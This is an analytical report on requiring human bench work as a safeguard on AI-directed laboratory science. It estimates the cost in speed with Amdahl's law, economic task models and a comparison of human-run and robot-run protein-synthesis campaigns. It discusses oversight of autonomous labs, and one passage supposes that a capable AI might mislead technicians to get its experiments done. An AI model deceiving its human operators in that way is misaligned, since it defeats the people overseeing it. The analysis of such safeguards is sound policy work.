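# Human Laboratory Work as a Safeguard on AI-Directed Science: What It Costs in Speed and Whether It Can Survive Competition

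## Why human bench work could act as a safeguard, and why its speed matters

A human-execution safeguard is a rule or practice under which an artificial intelligence (AI) may design experiments but people must carry them out physically. It concerns sciences such as biology and chemistry, where an idea counts for little until someone has tested it through bench work, also called wet-lab work, such as mixing reagents, growing cells and measuring the results. For most of the history of these sciences, nobody needed such a rule because experiments couldn't be done without people.

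Two developments have changed that. First, AI systems now search data, propose hypotheses and design molecules quickly. Coley (2026), a chemical engineer at MIT, writes in *AI & the Discovery of Molecules through Autonomous Laboratories* that the field has no shortage of ideas and that the bottleneck is making and testing new matter. Second, robots have taken over some of that work. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, traces this development back to Adam, a robotic system for yeast genetics that in the 2000s became the first machine to make new discoveries through its own cycles of hypothesis and experiment. Its successor, Eve, searched for drug candidates. King considers Eve the ancestor of today's autonomous laboratories (also called self-driving laboratories), in which software chooses the experiments and machines carry out most of the physical steps. In King's sense,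 a laboratory with robots is autonomous only if its software also interprets each result and uses it to choose the next experiment.

A laboratory with the necessary software and robots could run AI-directed research with nobody present. Requiring people to do the bench work would keep them involved in the research, but it would also slow the research down, and a competitor might decide not to accept that delay.

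### One research cycle

A research cycle is one round of choosing an experiment, running it, reading the result and choosing the next. Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden built a system that runs these cycles with brewer's yeast, and The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments* describes one cycle in enough detail to follow.

To start the cycle, software searched about 60,000 recorded relationships in yeast biology for patterns, combined the patterns with measurements of the small molecules inside cells, and produced 1,933 candidate hypotheses involving 16 amino acids. A typical hypothesis is that extra arginine, one of those amino acids, changes how yeast copes with caffeine. A language model then helped design a test within the laboratory's practical limits and turned the design into instructions for the equipment.

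A person or a robot then has to put yeast, growth medium, caffeine and arginine into the right containers. The yeast takes the same number of hours to grow either way. Instruments track the growth, and at the end a mass spectrometer, which identifies molecules by their mass, profiles the chemistry of the cells. In this case, arginine made caffeine slow the yeast's growth even more, and the system can use this result to refine its next question.

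AI can now do much of the choosing, designing and reading. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that Claude matched or outperformed leading human experts at designing proteins that bind to chosen targets, though Anthropic was testing its own model. People or robots still have to do the pipetting, loading and carrying in the middle of the cycle. At Chalmers, robots did most of this work, while people handled some of the physical tasks and chose which five amino acids to pursue.

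### How to measure the delay

Cycle time is how long one research cycle takes from start to finish, and it consists of hands-on time and process time. Hands-on time is the time spent on human bench work or on waiting for a person to be free to do it. If a plate sits in a refrigerator over the weekend because the technician has gone home, that weekend counts as hands-on time. Process time is the time the chemistry, the organism or the instrument needs, such as the length of an incubation, and neither people nor robots can skip it.

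The slowdown from the safeguard is the cycle time with human execution divided by the cycle time with robotic execution, everything else being equal. In an invented example, a yeast experiment waits half a day for a technician, takes the technician another half day, and then needs two days of growth and measurement, for a total of three days. A perfect robot, instantly available and infinitely fast, would cut the cycle to two days, so the safeguard slows this experiment by at most a factor of 1.5. This follows Amdahl's law, the rule that speeding up one part of a process helps only in proportion to the share of total time that part took.

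How much human bench work slows research depends on the experiment, and in some experiments the natural process takes far less time than in the yeast example. Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية… الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صميم الاكتشاف* describes PoLARIS, a platform from North Carolina State University and Brown University that makes light-emitting nanomaterials in tiny flowing droplets. It ran 120 experiments in 12 hours, or one every six minutes on average, and used the measurements to adjust the recipe as it went. If a person prepared each sample by hand, that work would probably take up most of the cycle, and the slowdown would be many times greater than with yeast.

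Throughput, by contrast, is the number of experiments a laboratory completes in a given period, including those run in parallel. Ten technicians can set up ten times as many plates as one, but the result from the first plate comes no sooner. That matters whenever the second experiment depends on the result of the first. Coley makes a related point about autonomous laboratories. He thinks they should be judged by how quickly they learn and how few dead ends they run into, rather than by how many experiments they perform in a day.

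### Approving, supervising and doing

A call for "a human in the loop" can mean that a person approves the plan, supervises the robot, or does the bench work. These arrangements affect speed very differently.

Plan approval came up in the debate over AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which AI agents turn plain-language requests into molecular biology experiments. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) collects the reactions. The synthetic biologist Julius Lucks objected that people who set up an operation there are then no longer in the loop. Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's creators, answered that the laboratory would need explicit human-authorisation steps and a way to monitor and pause experiments. In a separate commentary, James Zou called for screening proposed experiments before they run. Machines would still do the bench work under all of these proposals.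 One signature can cover a thousand reactions, so the delay hardly grows with the amount of pipetting, and approval therefore looks like a faster substitute for human execution.

The clearest example of people supervising robots is the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, which makes and tests new inorganic materials. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes its robots working past midnight until a rack jams or a precursor runs out. A sleeping graduate student then gets an e-mail and a Slack alert, logs in from bed, checks the cameras and tries to fix the fault. The research waits for a human only when something has gone wrong. In a second example, OpenAI's GPT-5 designed protein-production tests for Ginkgo Bioworks' robots, and *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* reports only limited human intervention.

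Only when a person does the bench work does hands-on time limit the speed of experiments, and only that arrangement is a human-execution safeguard. It would also cap autonomy on King's scale of 0 to 5. At Level 3, a system selects and executes experiments itself within boundaries that people have set, so a laboratory under a human-execution rule would stay below that level however much of the thinking its AI did.

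Real laboratories mix these arrangements. At AutoDNA, as Turner points out, people built and configured the system, prepared the reagents, restocked the supplies and dealt with a few equipment failures. If they withdrew this labour, the laboratory would eventually stop. But while the supplies last, no person has to act for a particular design to be carried out.

No one seems to have argued in print for a general rule that humans must carry out the laboratory work. Researchers ask instead for human authority over the machines, which a person could exercise without doing any bench work. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), a community roadmap, gives priority to reliable override, screening and audit at the point where digital plans become physical actions. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) calls for explicit, logged human authority over goals, scope and ambiguous outcomes.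 The trade magazine GEN tells its readers to forget self-driving laboratories and keep humans in charge, by which it means setting objectives and interpreting results.

Human execution is better described as today's default practice, which one of the leading AI companies follows in its own laboratory. Anthropic formed a biology research group with a laboratory in the spring of 2026, and its *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced the first results. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 Claude agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours and picked out 20 candidates, work that the company says would take an expert weeks or months. Human scientists then did all the experiments. The discovery itself is shaky. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like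 discovery is sparking controversy* reports that nobody yet knows what the enzyme system does, that no peer-reviewed journal has published the work, and that a University of Copenhagen researcher says he had already found essentially the same thing. The project is still a very clear example of the division of labour, though the arrangement is provisional, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not rule out letting Claude operate the equipment later, with safeguards.

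### What people hope human hands would do

Human bench work might slow AI-directed research enough for people to understand each result and object to the next experiment before it begins. The person at the bench might also notice something wrong and refuse to continue. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety framework for autonomous laboratories, points out that traditional laboratory safety assumes human presence, judgement and the ability to intervene, and that current AI models lack the sense of physical danger that people acquire through training and experience. Human bench work could also limit an AI's power, because an AI that cannot do the work itself depends on people, and its experiments stop if enough of them stop cooperating.

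These benefits are open to dispute. A technician who receives one step of a long protocol may see no reason to refuse it, because a series of routine operations can make a dangerous product. Zou's distinction between operational safety and biosecurity applies here, since spotting a spill takes a different skill from recognising that someone intends to misuse the result. An employer can also pressure technicians, and a capable AI might mislead them. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* adds that a biological protocol can do harm as information, without any robot executing it, and requiring human bench work would not prevent that. Delay also harms people, because the molecules that Coley says the world needs include medicines for diseases that have no treatment.

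We can work out how much the safeguard slows research without settling any of this. Whether the safeguard can last depends heavily on the size of that slowdown. A laboratory might put up with a slowdown factor of 1.1 for years out of caution or habit, but a factor of 100 would make it very hard to keep up with a rival that had automated.

### The argument against its survival

The reasoning that leads people to expect human execution to disappear has four premises:

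1. AI makes experimental ideas cheap, so laboratories have many more experiments worth running than they can run.
2. Human hands then become the limit on the speed of research.
3. Replacing the hands with machines removes the limit, and the gain is worth more than the machines cost.
4. Rivals therefore replace them, and a laboratory that keeps human execution must follow or fall behind.

The evidence that AI generates ideas easily comes from records of what AI systems produce and how much of it survives testing. TechRadar's *Anthropic wants to use Claude AI to help discover new lifesaving drugs* reports that Divergence Labs, a company working on a food-allergy treatment, used Claude to generate about 35,000 molecular designs within a month. Initial experiments found 23 that did one of the two jobs the treatment requires. At another company, BigHat Biosciences, researchers with Claude and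 automated equipment made and tested about 1,010 antibody variants in ten weeks. The projects differ too much for a proper comparison, but roughly 8,000 designs a week against 100 tests a week gives some idea of the imbalance between designing and testing. Many of the AI's ideas will be bad, and Coley says that top-scoring AI-designed molecules often underperform once chemists have made them. This does not reduce the bench work, because if nobody can tell the good designs from the bad ones on a screen, somebody has to test more of them.

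Finding out whether human hands are the limit requires time accounting, direct comparisons of human-run and robot-run experiments, and observation of what people still do in working laboratories. Coley's claim that making and testing are the bottleneck doesn't settle the question, because making and testing include process time as well as hands-on time. Andrew Beam of Lila Sciences, a start-up that builds AI for scientific reasoning, has a more basic objection. He told Scientific American that most Nobel-level discoveries are limited by intelligence rather than throughput, so brute force yields a slightly better drug but no breakthrough. He has a commercial interest in that view, though he may well be right about the past. But if AI supplies the missing intelligence, his objection will no longer apply, and the speed of testing will matter more than before.

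What companies and governments spend on automation, and what they get for it, is relevant to the third premise. NPR's *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots* reports that Ginkgo's founders started from the many hours people spent mixing chemicals and pipetting by hand, and according to Scientific American the company now aims to make the lab bench extinct. The same article puts the A-Lab at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher but doesn't explain how this was measured. It adds that the A-Lab's 2023 paper, which claimed dozens of new materials in a matter of days, needed a correction after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new. When people must check results by hand, those results are worth less than the reported speed suggests.

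Machines also have to be able to do the work. In *For automation the wet lab has an incredibly long tail*, Carroll (2026) describes cycling to a shop for a fresh coconut as a first-year doctoral student, cracking it open in the laboratory and filtering the water for an experiment. Coconut water contains substances that help plant cells recover after losing their walls. Nobody is likely to build a robot for this task, though Carroll expects automation to be very valuable for tests that laboratories run at scale.

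The evidence for the last premise comes from models of competition, the history of other burdensome safeguards, and law. People who run laboratories already talk in terms of competition. Michael Witherell, who directs Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, told Scientific American that "we need to go faster than China." But the "therefore" in the premise rests on the assumption that each laboratory is free to choose whether to automate. A rule that bound all the competitors would remove most of the advantage of automating first, if someone could check who was obeying it.

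## The arithmetic of the research cycle

Amdahl's law limits how much a laboratory can speed up its research by handing its bench work to robots. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made the underlying argument in 1967 about computers with several processors, but it applies to any process in which only one part speeds up.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose a job takes one unit of time and somebody finds a way to do a share p of it k times faster. The rest of the job still takes 1 − p. The improved part now takes p/k instead of p, so the whole job takes (1 − p) + p/k. Dividing the old time by the new one gives the speed-up S:

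S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

As k grows, p/k shrinks towards zero and S approaches its ceiling of 1/(1 − p). If p is 50%, the job can become at most twice as fast, and if p is 90%, at most ten times as fast.

In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman uses Amdahl's law to argue against the claim that AI will soon multiply the pace of biomedical research. If reading the literature and generating hypotheses take 5% of a project's time, making them 100 times faster reduces the total to 0.95 + 0.0005 = 0.9505 of the original. That saves 4.95% of the time, an overall speedup of about 1.05 times. Even an infinitely fast AI would save only 5%. Blekhman chose the 5% share as an illustration, and nobody has measured it.

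Duraisamy, in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, makes similar guesses for whole fields. In pure mathematics, perhaps 90% of the bottleneck is intelligence and routine labour, which allows a tenfold speedup. In commercial aviation, the share might be 30% because somebody still has to build prototypes, run thousands of hours of physical tests and convince regulators. That allows a speedup of about 1.4 times. Duraisamy adds that the proportions could change once AI passes some threshold.

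When AI cuts the thinking time in a laboratory's research cycle, bench work makes up a larger share of the shorter cycle. Blekhman and Duraisamy use Amdahl's law to show how little AI can speed up research while the other steps stay slow, but the same law implies that the better AI gets, the more there is to gain from automating the bench.

### A formula for the price

So far we have split cycle time into hands-on time and process time. That is too coarse here, because it leaves no place for the time that AI saves. A fuller version has four parts, each in days:

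- a is thinking time, spent choosing and designing the experiment and interpreting the result.
- h is hands-on time.
- b is process time.
- m is time lost to supplies and paperwork.

With robots at the bench, a robotic time r takes the place of h. The slowdown from human execution, or the price of the safeguard, is then:

P = (a + h + b + m) / (a + r + b + m)

This is Amdahl's law again, with p equal to h's share of the human-run cycle and k equal to h/r. Subtracting 1 from both sides makes it easier to see what drives the price:

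P − 1 = (h − r) / (a + r + b + m)

The numerator is the number of days the robot saves, and the denominator is the length of the robot-run cycle. Better AI reduces a, which shrinks the denominator but doesn't change the numerator. As long as the robot is faster than the person, the slowdown from human bench work therefore grows as AI improves. It also grows when anything else in the cycle gets faster, such as organism growth or ethics review. It can never exceed h/r, the value it would reach if bench work were the whole cycle.

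The same delay slows research proportionally more when the cycle is short. If a robot saves six days per cycle, using people instead makes a 60-day robot-run cycle 1.1 times as long and a six-day cycle twice as long.

### Three invented laboratories

The following cases use made-up numbers. In each, AI cuts the thinking time a hundredfold, from 8 days to 0.08 (about two hours). Human bench work takes 7 days, including waiting, and robotic bench work takes 1 day. Only the process time and the supply and paperwork time differ between cases.

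| Invented case | b | m | Human-run cycle before and after AI | Robot-run cycle before and after AI | Price before AI | Price after AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cell work | 4 | 1 | 20 → 12.08 days | 14 → 6.08 days | 1.43 | 1.99 |
| Mouse study | 90 | 5 | 110 → 102.08 days | 104 → 96.08 days | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| Fast flow chemistry | 0.2 | 0.3 | 15.5 → 7.58 days | 9.5 → 1.58 days | 1.63 | 4.80 |

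The process times are realistic enough for the purpose. McCarty notes in *Levers for Biological Progress* that human cells divide about once a day, so four days allow roughly four doublings. Ninety days is short for a mouse study. According to Blekhman, breeding mice to the right genotype takes many months, and some disease models give no meaningful results until the animals have aged. In flow chemistry, reagents react while moving through narrow tubes, so the reaction itself may take only minutes.

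In the cell laboratory, hands-on time grows from 35% of the human-run cycle to 58% once AI does the thinking. Keeping that work human then makes the cycle about 2.0 times as long as it would be with robots, up from about 1.4 times. AI alone makes the original 20-day cycle 1.7 times faster and robots alone make it 1.4 times faster, but together they make it 3.3 times faster, more than the product of the two. A laboratory that already has good AI therefore has a stronger reason to buy robots than one without it.

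The mouse laboratory has hardly any reason to buy robots. They save six days in a cycle of more than three months, and AI barely changes this because thinking was never a large part of the cycle. People complete 3.6 cycles a year and robots 3.8. In flow chemistry, people complete 48 cycles a year and robots 231.

The slowdown can be well above 4.8-fold when the robot needs only minutes per experiment. PoLARIS, the nanomaterials platform, ran an experiment every six minutes. If a person needed an hour to do what the machine does in one of those minutes, each cycle would take 65 minutes, about 11 times as long.

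These results assume that human bench work takes a week. If a technician is available at once and finishes in two days, the slowdown falls to a factor of 1.2 for cell work and 1.6 for flow chemistry. Realistic values of h and r have to come from measured human and robot rates.

Robots may also fail more often than people. McCarty quotes Sam Rodriques, who runs the research organisation FutureHouse, on a project that kept failing because a chemical was leaching from a rubber gasket into the cell cultures. His laboratory took six months to find the cause, and he argues that a robot would have to notice an oily film on the dish to do the same. If half of all robotic cycles had to be repeated and no human ones did, a usable result would take two robotic cycles on average. In the cell laboratory that comes to 12.16 days, slightly more than the 12.08 days people need, so the safeguard would not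 slow the research.

The slowdown therefore varies too much between fields for a single figure to mean much. A rule covering all laboratories would barely slow a mouse researcher but would take away most of a flow chemist's speed. Microbiology falls in between. *E. coli* divides about every 20 minutes in good conditions, so half a day is often enough growing time. With b = 0.5 and everything else as in the cell laboratory, the slowdown factor is 3.3. Many of the experiments that worry biosecurity experts involve microbes, so the safeguard may slow research considerably in some of the areas where people most want it.

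Human laboratory work may also slow research by a larger factor as biologists find ways to speed up biology. McCarty suggests several, including bacteria with smaller genomes, methods that copy DNA without living cells, and *Vibrio natriegens*, a salt-marsh bacterium that doubles every 9.4 minutes. He thinks such changes could take a day or two off common experiments. Cutting b from four days to two in the cell laboratory would raise the factor from 2.0 to 2.5.

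### Running experiments side by side

A laboratory that has to use human hands can always hire more of them. In 1988 the computer scientist John Gustafson raised a similar point about Amdahl's law. People who get a bigger computer, he observed, usually take on a bigger problem instead of solving the old one sooner. Let s be the share of the running time that goes to steps nobody can divide up, and let N be the number of workers. Gustafson's law gives the speed-up relative to one worker doing the same enlarged job:

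S = s + (1 − s) × N

Unlike Amdahl's formula, this one has no ceiling, because the job grows with the workforce.

In the cell laboratory, ten technicians could each prepare one experiment while all ten experiments share the same planning, approval and incubation. If the seven hands-on days include no waiting, the batch takes 12.08 days. One technician would need 70 days of bench work plus the shared 5.08, or about 75 days in total, so ten technicians are 6.2 times as fast. To match a robotic laboratory's yearly output, a human-run laboratory needs about twice as many teams for cell experiments and nearly five times as many for flow chemistry, and it must pay the extra wages to keep the safeguard.

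Money is much less useful when each experiment depends on the one before. Ten consecutive rounds of cell work take 121 days when people do it and 61 when robots do.

Hiring more technicians can shorten the wait for one. If four of the seven hands-on days in the cell laboratory are spent waiting, hiring enough people to eliminate the queue reduces h to three days and the slowdown factor to 1.3. Extra staff can shorten the remaining three days of actual work only if several people can divide up a single experiment.

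A laboratory can also reduce the number of rounds by running more tests in each one. Suppose it is searching for the dose at which a drug begins to work, and that dose lies in one of 1,024 narrow ranges. Testing one dose per round halves the possibilities each time, so the search takes ten rounds and ten tests. Testing three doses per round cuts the possibilities to a quarter each time, so it takes five rounds and 15 tests. With the cell laboratory's timings, five human rounds take 60 days and ten robotic rounds take 61, so five extra tests make up for the entire delay. Finishing in two rounds would require far more tests, with 31 doses per round and 62 in total.

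A robotic laboratory can also run wider rounds and finish in 30 days, so widening helps people catch up only if the robotic laboratory doesn't do it too. Some work can't be widened at all. For example, a chemist can't start the second step of a synthesis without the product of the first.

### Choosing better experiments

If AI chose experiments well enough, a laboratory would need fewer of them, and the slowness of human lab work might matter less. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) gives a simple way to calculate how many tests are needed. In its example, a team is looking for a small molecule that binds to a malfunctioning protein. An AI model proposes candidates, and each physical test succeeds with probability γ, so the team needs 1/γ tests on average. If a better model raises γ from 1% to 2%, the expected number of tests falls from 100 to 50.

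With one test per cycle and the timings of the cell laboratory, a better model cuts the human-run search from 1,208 days to 604 and the robotic search from 608 days to 304. The human-run search still takes 2.0 times as long, because both laboratories use the better model, but the gap shrinks from 600 days to 300. If AI became so good that the first test always worked, human execution would add six days in total, and few people would care about the ratio.

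Choosing experiments better therefore makes the safeguard easier to tolerate, but doesn't reduce the proportion by which it slows research. How much easier depends on how well AI can predict biology. McCarty doubts that such prediction is close. Biologists often can't tell in advance whether *E. coli* will make a working protein from a plant gene, and building a model that could would itself take a great many experiments. A laboratory with better AI also might not run fewer experiments, since it could use the spare capacity to pursue questions that weren't previously worth the effort.

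### Grants, approvals and trials

Most of Blekhman's essay is about delays outside laboratory work. A grant takes 12 to 18 months from submission to award. Ethical approval, biosafety approval and agreements to share materials or data can each take many months, and recruiting participants for a clinical study takes years. A few extra days of pipetting seem trivial compared with these delays.

The safeguard adds proportionally much less time once waits outside the laboratory are counted. Suppose a project waits 15 months for a grant and then runs ten consecutive cycles of cell work. It takes 577 days with human hands and 517 with robots, so the safeguard makes it only 12% longer. The percentage would be lower still for a new medicine. *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* (Oettl, 2026) puts clinical trials at more than ten years. If 50 cycles of cell work come before a ten-year trial, the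 safeguard lengthens the whole path by less than 8%.

This is the best reason to think that medicine could tolerate the safeguard, but it holds only while the other delays last. Blekhman wants funders to decide within four weeks. With such a grant, the same ten-cycle project would take 149 days with people and 89 with robots, and the ratio would rise to 1.7. A well-funded company may not need a grant, and it can prepare approvals in advance, as the start-up Capable did with its animal protocols. A single approval may also cover hundreds of cycles. Human execution therefore causes the smallest proportional slowdown at slow, grant-funded institutions, while a company with its own money and laboratory faces a slowdown closer to that of the research cycle alone.

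It also depends on what people are racing for. A ten-year trial hardly matters to a company racing to patent a molecule or publish a method, because that race ends before the trial begins.

### How economists model the same limit

Economists face the same problem when they ask how much automation can speed up a whole economy. They divide production into tasks and ask how well more of one can make up for less of another. They measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%. An abundant input can stand in for a scarce one if the elasticity is above one, but the scarce input limits total output if it is below one.

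The economists Benjamin Jones of Northwestern University and Charles Jones of Stanford have done much of this work. Their 2019 model with Philippe Aghion treats AI as the automation of tasks that substitute poorly for one another. According to Jones and Tonetti's summary of the model in *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), tasks that resist automation can hold growth back, but growth can become explosive if AI completely takes over the production of both goods and ideas. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* cites the 2019 work for the point that automating most tasks has very different effects from automating all of them. A human-execution rule would permanently prevent a laboratory from going beyond automating most of its tasks to automating all of them.

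Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti have since developed the idea of weak links. They also set the elasticity of substitution between tasks below one, so even if every task but one produced an infinite amount, total output would be no greater than the output of the remaining task. Within a task, however, they treat people and machines as perfect substitutes. A farmer can till the same soil by hand, with an ox or with a tractor, and picks whichever is cheapest. The safeguard would forbid replacing people with machines at the bench, so the bench would remain a weak link however productive the other steps became.

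Their historical results suggest that this kind of restriction can greatly reduce productivity growth. They calculate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, but had kept improving the machines they already used, 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. The figure is preliminary, and they identified the automated tasks by asking ChatGPT, a step they call heroic. The calculation also stops new automation for all tasks, whereas the safeguard would stop it for only one kind.

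*Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) objects that Jones assumes a fixed set of tasks and overestimates how much weak links will slow growth. Jones's fastest scenario has growth reaching 13% by 2040, while Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%. Jones and Tonetti allow for new ways of doing old tasks, but not for entirely new tasks. The objection matters for laboratories if AI finds research methods that need no bench work. A reliable computer simulation of a cell, for example, would make many experiments unnecessary, and a rule about who carries out experiments would then restrict much less than its supporters intended.

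Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, uses desktop computers to illustrate a weak link. People now have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times more productive, because they still have to decide what to compute. He also warns that weak links may speed up the risks of AI even as they slow its benefits, since damage to one link can do great harm, and he mentions the misuse of a virology laboratory. How much the safeguard delays research therefore doesn't measure how much harm it prevents, since a dangerous experiment may need only one cycle.

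Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies the task approach to research, and his model contains Amdahl's law as a special case. He averages the outputs of all research tasks, with a parameter θ that sets how heavily the slowest tasks weigh. At θ = −1 the average is harmonic, as in Amdahl's law, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half. His earlier study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated θ at around −1 for the median scientific or technological field. Those estimates came from differences between the people on research teams, so they may not apply to machines.

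Jones then supposes that machines and other non-labour inputs account for a third of research spending and become infinitely productive. Amdahl's law alone would give a speed-up of 1.5. Jones gets 2.25, because the laboratory can also move the money it no longer spends on those tasks to the slower ones. Spending on the slower tasks rises by half, which multiplies the speed-up by another 1.5. This second gain is available where work is waiting for technicians, since the laboratory can hire more of them, but not where it is waiting for an incubation, whose length doesn't depend on the budget.

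Larger accelerations require AI to take over tasks that people do now. If infinitely capable machines took over a quarter of these tasks, research could become at most four times as fast per dollar, or 225 times as fast if they took over 90%. The safeguard would limit this acceleration by reserving bench work for people. If bench work made up 40% of what people in research now do (an invented figure), and perfect machines did everything else, progress could be at most 14 times as fast as today. Process time would keep the real figure lower.

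Agrawal and his co-authors instead model research productivity as a product of four stages, α × β × γ × δ, where α stands for generating questions, β for ideas, γ for designs and δ for the number of tests a scientist can perform in a given time. A gain at one stage fully offsets a proportionally equal loss at another, which corresponds to an elasticity of one. If human execution halves δ, a model that proposes designs twice as likely to succeed makes up for it. This assumption is more favourable to the safeguard than the weak-link models, in which improvements at other stages help less and less.

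Better questions, ideas and designs can compensate for slow testing only up to a limit. In Agrawal and colleagues' full equation, the terms for all three are probabilities, so none can exceed one. Even if all three were perfect, a scientist could produce successes no faster than δ, the rate of testing. This limit is loose in software because, as Oettl points out, testing is digital too and AI can repeat the whole process thousands of times without touching the physical world. In drug discovery, testing is physical, so it becomes the bottleneck as design gets faster.

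## Direct comparisons of human-run and robot-run experiments

The price formula needs realistic values for human and robotic bench time. Timing a team of people and a set of robots on the same experiments would provide them, but no one seems to have published such a comparison for a whole research project. The closest thing is a pair of projects that worked on the same chemistry, one with people at the bench and the other with robots.

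### One problem, two laboratories

Both projects concerned cell-free protein synthesis, a way of making proteins without growing living cells. Researchers break open bacteria, keep the liquid from inside them (the lysate), and add DNA that encodes the protein they want, along with salts, amino acids, energy sources and other ingredients. The ingredients interact, so finding a cheap mixture that makes plenty of protein takes many tests. Both teams tested their recipes on the same protein, which is easy to measure because it glows green.

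In the human-run project, described in *Design-driven optimization of low-cost reagent formulations* (Olsen, Copeland and colleagues, 2026), researchers tested 1,231 recipes in 43 rounds. Of the first 908 recipes, 495 came from statistical programs and a machine-learning tool called METIS, and the researchers chose the other 413 using their own knowledge and observations. Their best recipe costs $60 in reagents per gram of protein, 84% less than the cheapest earlier one.

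In the robot-run project, GPT-5 designed the recipes and Ginkgo's machines in Boston mixed, incubated and measured them on plates with 384 small wells. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* reports that the team tested 29,527 recipes in six rounds over six months. With the best recipe, a gram of protein cost $422 in total, including lysate and DNA, which was 40% less than the $698 it cost with Olsen's recipe.

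| | Olsen and colleagues | GPT-5 with Ginkgo's robots |
|---|---|---|
| Recipes tested | 1,231 | 29,527 |
| Copies of each recipe | 3 | 4 |
| Rounds | 43 | 6 |
| Average recipes per round | 29 | 4,921 |
| Duration | 4 months (assumed) | 6 months |
| Recipes per month | 308 | 4,921 |
| Rounds per month | 11 | 1 |

On these figures, the robotic laboratory had 16 times the monthly throughput. The four months are an assumption, because Olsen and colleagues report the length of their campaign in hours of bench work rather than calendar months. The ratio would be 8 if the campaign took two months and 24 if it took six.

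Published counts of the robotic tests also differ. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports more than 36,000 recipes on 580 plates. The scientific paper gives the same total but attributes 29,527 recipes on 480 plates to the six rounds that GPT-5 designed. The rest may be preliminary or follow-up tests. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* reports that all 36,000 were tested in two months, but the paper gives that duration for the last three rounds alone.

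### Many small rounds or a few large ones

Unlike the throughput figures, the last row of the table favors the human-run laboratory, which completed about eleven rounds a month while the robotic laboratory completed one. Some of Olsen's rounds ran in parallel, so the interval between them isn't a true cycle time. Even so, the human-run laboratory had many more chances to learn from a result before choosing the next test.

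Olsen and colleagues spent about 175 hours on wet-lab work. That can't include the incubations, since 43 rounds at 20 hours each would take 860 hours. The bench work averaged about four hours a round, so a round with a 20-hour incubation takes 24 hours. A robot that did the bench work instantly would cut that to 20. Human execution would therefore slow a round of this size by a factor of at most 1.2. This estimate leaves out planning time, which would lower the factor, and any wait for a free technician, which would raise it.

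One person would need months to pipette a round of nearly 5,000 recipes, but the laboratory could share the work among several people. Olsen's team prepared three copies of each recipe, or 3,693 reactions, at an average of 2.8 minutes per reaction. The robots prepared four copies of each recipe, or about 118,000 reactions. At the human pace, that would take 5,600 hours, or six months of 40-hour weeks for between five and six people.

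This is only an extrapolation. The 175 hours may leave out some of the preparation, and people who pipetted all day for half a year would probably slow down and make more mistakes. Still, the estimate is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that autonomous laboratories can run thousands of reactions in the time a human team might run dozens. The robots completed an average of 27 reactions an hour, counting day and night over the six months, compared with 21 an hour for a person on Olsen's team while at the bench. The robots' peak rate was surely much higher, but they can't have worked at that rate on this project for most of the six months.

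The 16-fold gap in throughput arose largely because Olsen's team pipetted for only 175 hours over four months, or about ten hours a week. They stopped when they reached their goal of less than $100 in reagents per gram. A team that wanted more recipes could have spent more hours at the bench.

### Where the six months went

The reactions took up very little of the robotic project's six months. They usually incubated for 20 hours, so if all the plates in a round incubated together, six rounds would need 120 hours, or five days, which is under 3% of the total. Dispensing can't account for the rest either. Even if the machines had taken an hour per plate (an assumed figure) and handled one plate at a time, 480 plates would have taken 20 days.

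The team describes other work that could have filled the time but doesn't say how long any of it took. In the first round, copies of the same recipe often gave results that varied by more than 40%, so Ginkgo's staff tested the stock solutions by hand and reformulated several of them. They also bought ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested, switched to a different DNA design, ordered DNA in bulk from an outside company, and improved the way they made lysate. The robots had other work to do as well, and in busy periods some plates stayed in the incubator for up to 30 hours. These jobs and the waits between them plausibly took up most of the six months, though this is an inference.

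If that is right, the robotic laboratory was waiting for people much of the time. In terms of the price formula, the robotic time r was far from zero and the time lost to supplies was large, and both lower the price of human execution. Some of the delay probably came from doing this for the first time. The first three rounds took four months, and the last three took two, even though they tested more recipes.

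### Why the robots did not make 16 times the progress

Olsen and colleagues cut the cost of reagents to about a sixth of the previous best. The robotic project then cut the total cost by 40%, using 24 times as many recipes. Comparing the savings per recipe would understate what the robotic project achieved, because it started from a recipe that Olsen's team had already made cheap. After Olsen's work, lysate and DNA made up more than 90% of the total cost, and improving the other ingredients could save little of that.

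Crediting the whole 40% to robotic speed would be just as misleading, because the big improvement came in the fourth round, when the team changed several things at once. The three earlier rounds had used half the plates. In the fourth, the team gave GPT-5 internet access, a computer with data-analysis software, more detailed measurements, and the preprint in which Olsen's team had described its recipe. That round was also the first to use the better lysate and the new DNA. The results don't show how much each change contributed. However, GPT-5 had suggested several of the most important ingredients in Olsen's recipe before it received the preprint.

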